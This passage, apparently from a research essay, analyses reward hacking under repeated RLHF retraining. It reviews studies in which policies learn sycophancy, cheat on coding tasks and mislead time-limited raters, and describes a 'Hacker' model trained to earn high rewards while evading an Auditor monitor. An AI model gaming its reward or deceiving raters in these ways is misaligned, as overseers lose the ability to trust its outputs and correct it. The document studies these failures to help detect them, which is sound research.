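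Reward model errors seem to be concentrated among high-scoring responses. Beigi and colleagues examined a sample of responses that their reward model scored above 0.85. They found 74 exploits and 32 genuine responses in a test of sycophancy, 109 exploits and 10 genuine responses in a test of length bias, and 303 exploits and 2 genuine responses in coding. The proportions depend on which responses the team sampled, but a reward model could have good average accuracy and still be this unreliable on the responses that the policy learns to produce.

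Average accuracy can also miss more general damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed standard pairwise accuracy. When half of the labels were corrupt, choosing responses by their reward score was no better than choosing at random, even though the scores kept rising. Wu's corruption weakened the signal instead of inflating the scores of one kind of response, so the result is evidence against relying on accuracy but doesn't directly test worst-case error.

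The NLI results are too encouraging here. The twenty-round study reduced errors by 26%, a clear success for a classifier, but the same reduction in a reward model's errors might not help the policy at all if the worst error the policy could reach remained.

### An example with five exploits

Suppose a reward model overrates five habits by 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.4 points and scores everything else correctly. Suppose also that the KL penalty is weak and training can find all five habits. A fully trained policy then adopts the habit the reward model overrates most, and its score exceeds its true quality by the amount that habit is overrated. Each round of relabelling removes the largest remaining error.

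The developers also have a test set of 1,000 pairs. Each habit affects four pairs, which the reward model gets wrong until retraining removes the habit. The model gets only 735 of the 980 unaffected pairs right throughout, because some of them are nearly tied and the raters' choices are noisy.

| Rounds completed | Test accuracy, no new exploits | Gap, no new exploits | Gap if each fix creates an exploit half as large | Gap if each fix creates an exploit worth 2.5 |
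|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 74.7% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 75.1% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Even when the repair works perfectly, test accuracy rises by only 0.4 points a round, too little to distinguish from noise. The gap also falls slowly at first. The first two rounds remove 60% of the total overrating (5.6 of 9.3 points) but only 30% of the gap.

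If every correction creates a new exploit worth 2.5 points, the gap never drops below 2.5. The original habits worth 2.1, 1.2 and 0.4 points remain because there is always a larger one to correct first. If the test set predates the new exploits, accuracy still rises to 74.3% and then stops rising, only 1.2 points below the accuracy reached when the repair succeeds.

In the middle case, each new exploit is half as large as the one it replaces, so exploits relocate but slowly shrink. This may be the most realistic of the three cases for language models, though nobody has measured it.

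All three gaps are the same after one round, so researchers who retrain only once, as in the counselling study, can't tell which of these paths the process is on, even if they measure the gap perfectly.

### When raters share the weakness

In the twenty-round study, writers earned the bonus only if other people confirmed the label, so they had a reason to write examples that the model would mislabel but people would find clear.

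Iterated RLHF reinforces any behavior that raises the policy's score, including replies that merely look right to raters. Human verification removes many wrong labels from NLI data, but in iterated RLHF wrong labels can become part of the objective the policy is trained on.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made people with limited time more likely to approve wrong answers but barely improved the models' accuracy. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF, arguing in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of it may come from flaws in the training set-up.

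One task was to answer questions about stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens. According to the full version of the critique, training cut each story to 482 tokens, so the policy usually lacked the information it needed. The reward models received none of the story. Chandna's team restored the text, switched to a model that could read all of it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward.

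Cutting the stories again lowered accuracy but didn't bring back the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning may explain part of the difference. Chandna and colleagues also corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in the programming task, where training cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

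Wen's team replied that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since the raters in the library example couldn't see false references for much the same reason. But the original study is better evidence of what happens when nobody can check an answer than of how often this occurs in normal training.

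Raters may also be less sure of their preferences than their labels suggest. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, they missed 91% of the swaps. This is a different problem from a policy learning to mislead raters, but it suggests that asking raters to confirm their own choices is a weak check.

Many exploits don't depend on a human weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses that isolated one surface feature at a time. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Raters would tend to mark down responses with these features, so relabelling should be able to correct the models' errors.

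The balance may change over successive rounds, though. Relabelling removes the exploits that raters recognise, so the remaining exploits are increasingly ones that raters also fall for. Mislabelled items similarly build up among a good NLI model's apparent errors, but checkers can discard many of them.

### A trained adversary

Beigi and colleagues used a search method that falls between a human annotator and an ordinary policy. They trained a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a second network, the Auditor. The Auditor used the reward model's internal activations to estimate how likely a response was to be genuine.

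Like an NLI writer, the Hacker has an incentive to change tactics once its opponent learns to recognise the old ones. But it also resembles a policy, because its training rewards any response that scores well, whether or not the score is deserved. The researchers relied on a filter to choose which of the Hacker's responses to treat as exploits.

They then trained new policies with two defences. The first was to retrain the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. The second was to keep the original reward model and multiply its score by the square or cube of the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. With squaring, a response with an estimate of 90% keeps 81% of its reward, while one with an estimate of 20% keeps 4%.

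| Llama-3.1-8B policy | Sycophancy rate | Cheating on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| RLHF, no defence | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| RLHF, retrained reward model | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| RLHF, Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed about 73% of the increase in sycophancy but only 46% of the increase in cheating. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the policy finding ways around a one-time fix. The figures don't establish that, because both rates measure kinds of behaviour the team already knew about, and the old exploits may have survived retraining.

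In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to relocation, a Hacker trained only to exploit coding rewards also became more sycophantic, rising from 36.2% to 58.7% without any reward for sycophancy. Developers who repair one kind of exploit should therefore test for others outside that domain. The Auditor may miss exploits that come from flaws in the human preferences. It also stays fixed while the new policy trains, so the policy might find the Auditor's errors too if training runs long enough.

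### Measurements that separate convergence from relocation

Exploits can change from round to round even when the process is converging. In the five-exploit example, the policy moves from one exploit to the next whether or not retraining creates new ones. Developers therefore need to know whether successive exploits are getting smaller and whether retraining created them.

| Measurement after each round | Result if the process is converging | Result if exploits only relocate |
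|---|---|---|
| Frequency of every known exploit | Falls and stays low | May also fall and stay low |
| Gap between reward score and outside judgement | Shrinks towards zero | Levels off well above zero |
| Errors found by new searchers with the same time and no list | Fewer and milder | Different but equally serious |
| Earlier reward model's scores for a newly found exploit | Already too high | Roughly correct |
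| Wrong replies that raters approve, on prompts with known answers | Steady or falling | Possibly rising |

The frequency of known exploits is the easiest to measure. It can't distinguish the two outcomes by itself, but it is still needed to detect an old exploit coming back. If an exploit doesn't appear in 300 randomly sampled replies, its rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The same 300 replies can be used to check for every known exploit.

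The gap should be measured in fresh-policy tests that continue training well past the usual stopping point. The outside judges need to be different people from the raters, with enough time and the right tools to check each reply. Rounds should be compared at the same KL divergence so that a more cautious policy isn't mistaken for evidence of a better reward model.

Developers can easily check earlier reward models if they have saved them. Suppose a new counselling policy starts ending its replies with "Night." Developers can take 100 of these replies and write a second version of each with a normal ending. People then compare the two versions of each reply, and every saved reward model scores both.

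If people see no difference between the endings but the new reward model scores the curt one 2.5 points higher, it is overrating the curt ending. If the previous reward model scored it 2.4 points higher, the error already existed, and removing the larger exploits uncovered it. If the previous gap was only 0.1, retraining probably created the error. Repeated retraining can eventually correct a long series of existing errors, but it won't finish if each correction creates a new error of the same size.

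One or two rounds are too few for these measurements. In the five-exploit example, it takes three rounds for all the paths to separate, and real measurements would be noisier. Four or five rounds would be a reasonable minimum, with the same outside test and search budget each time.
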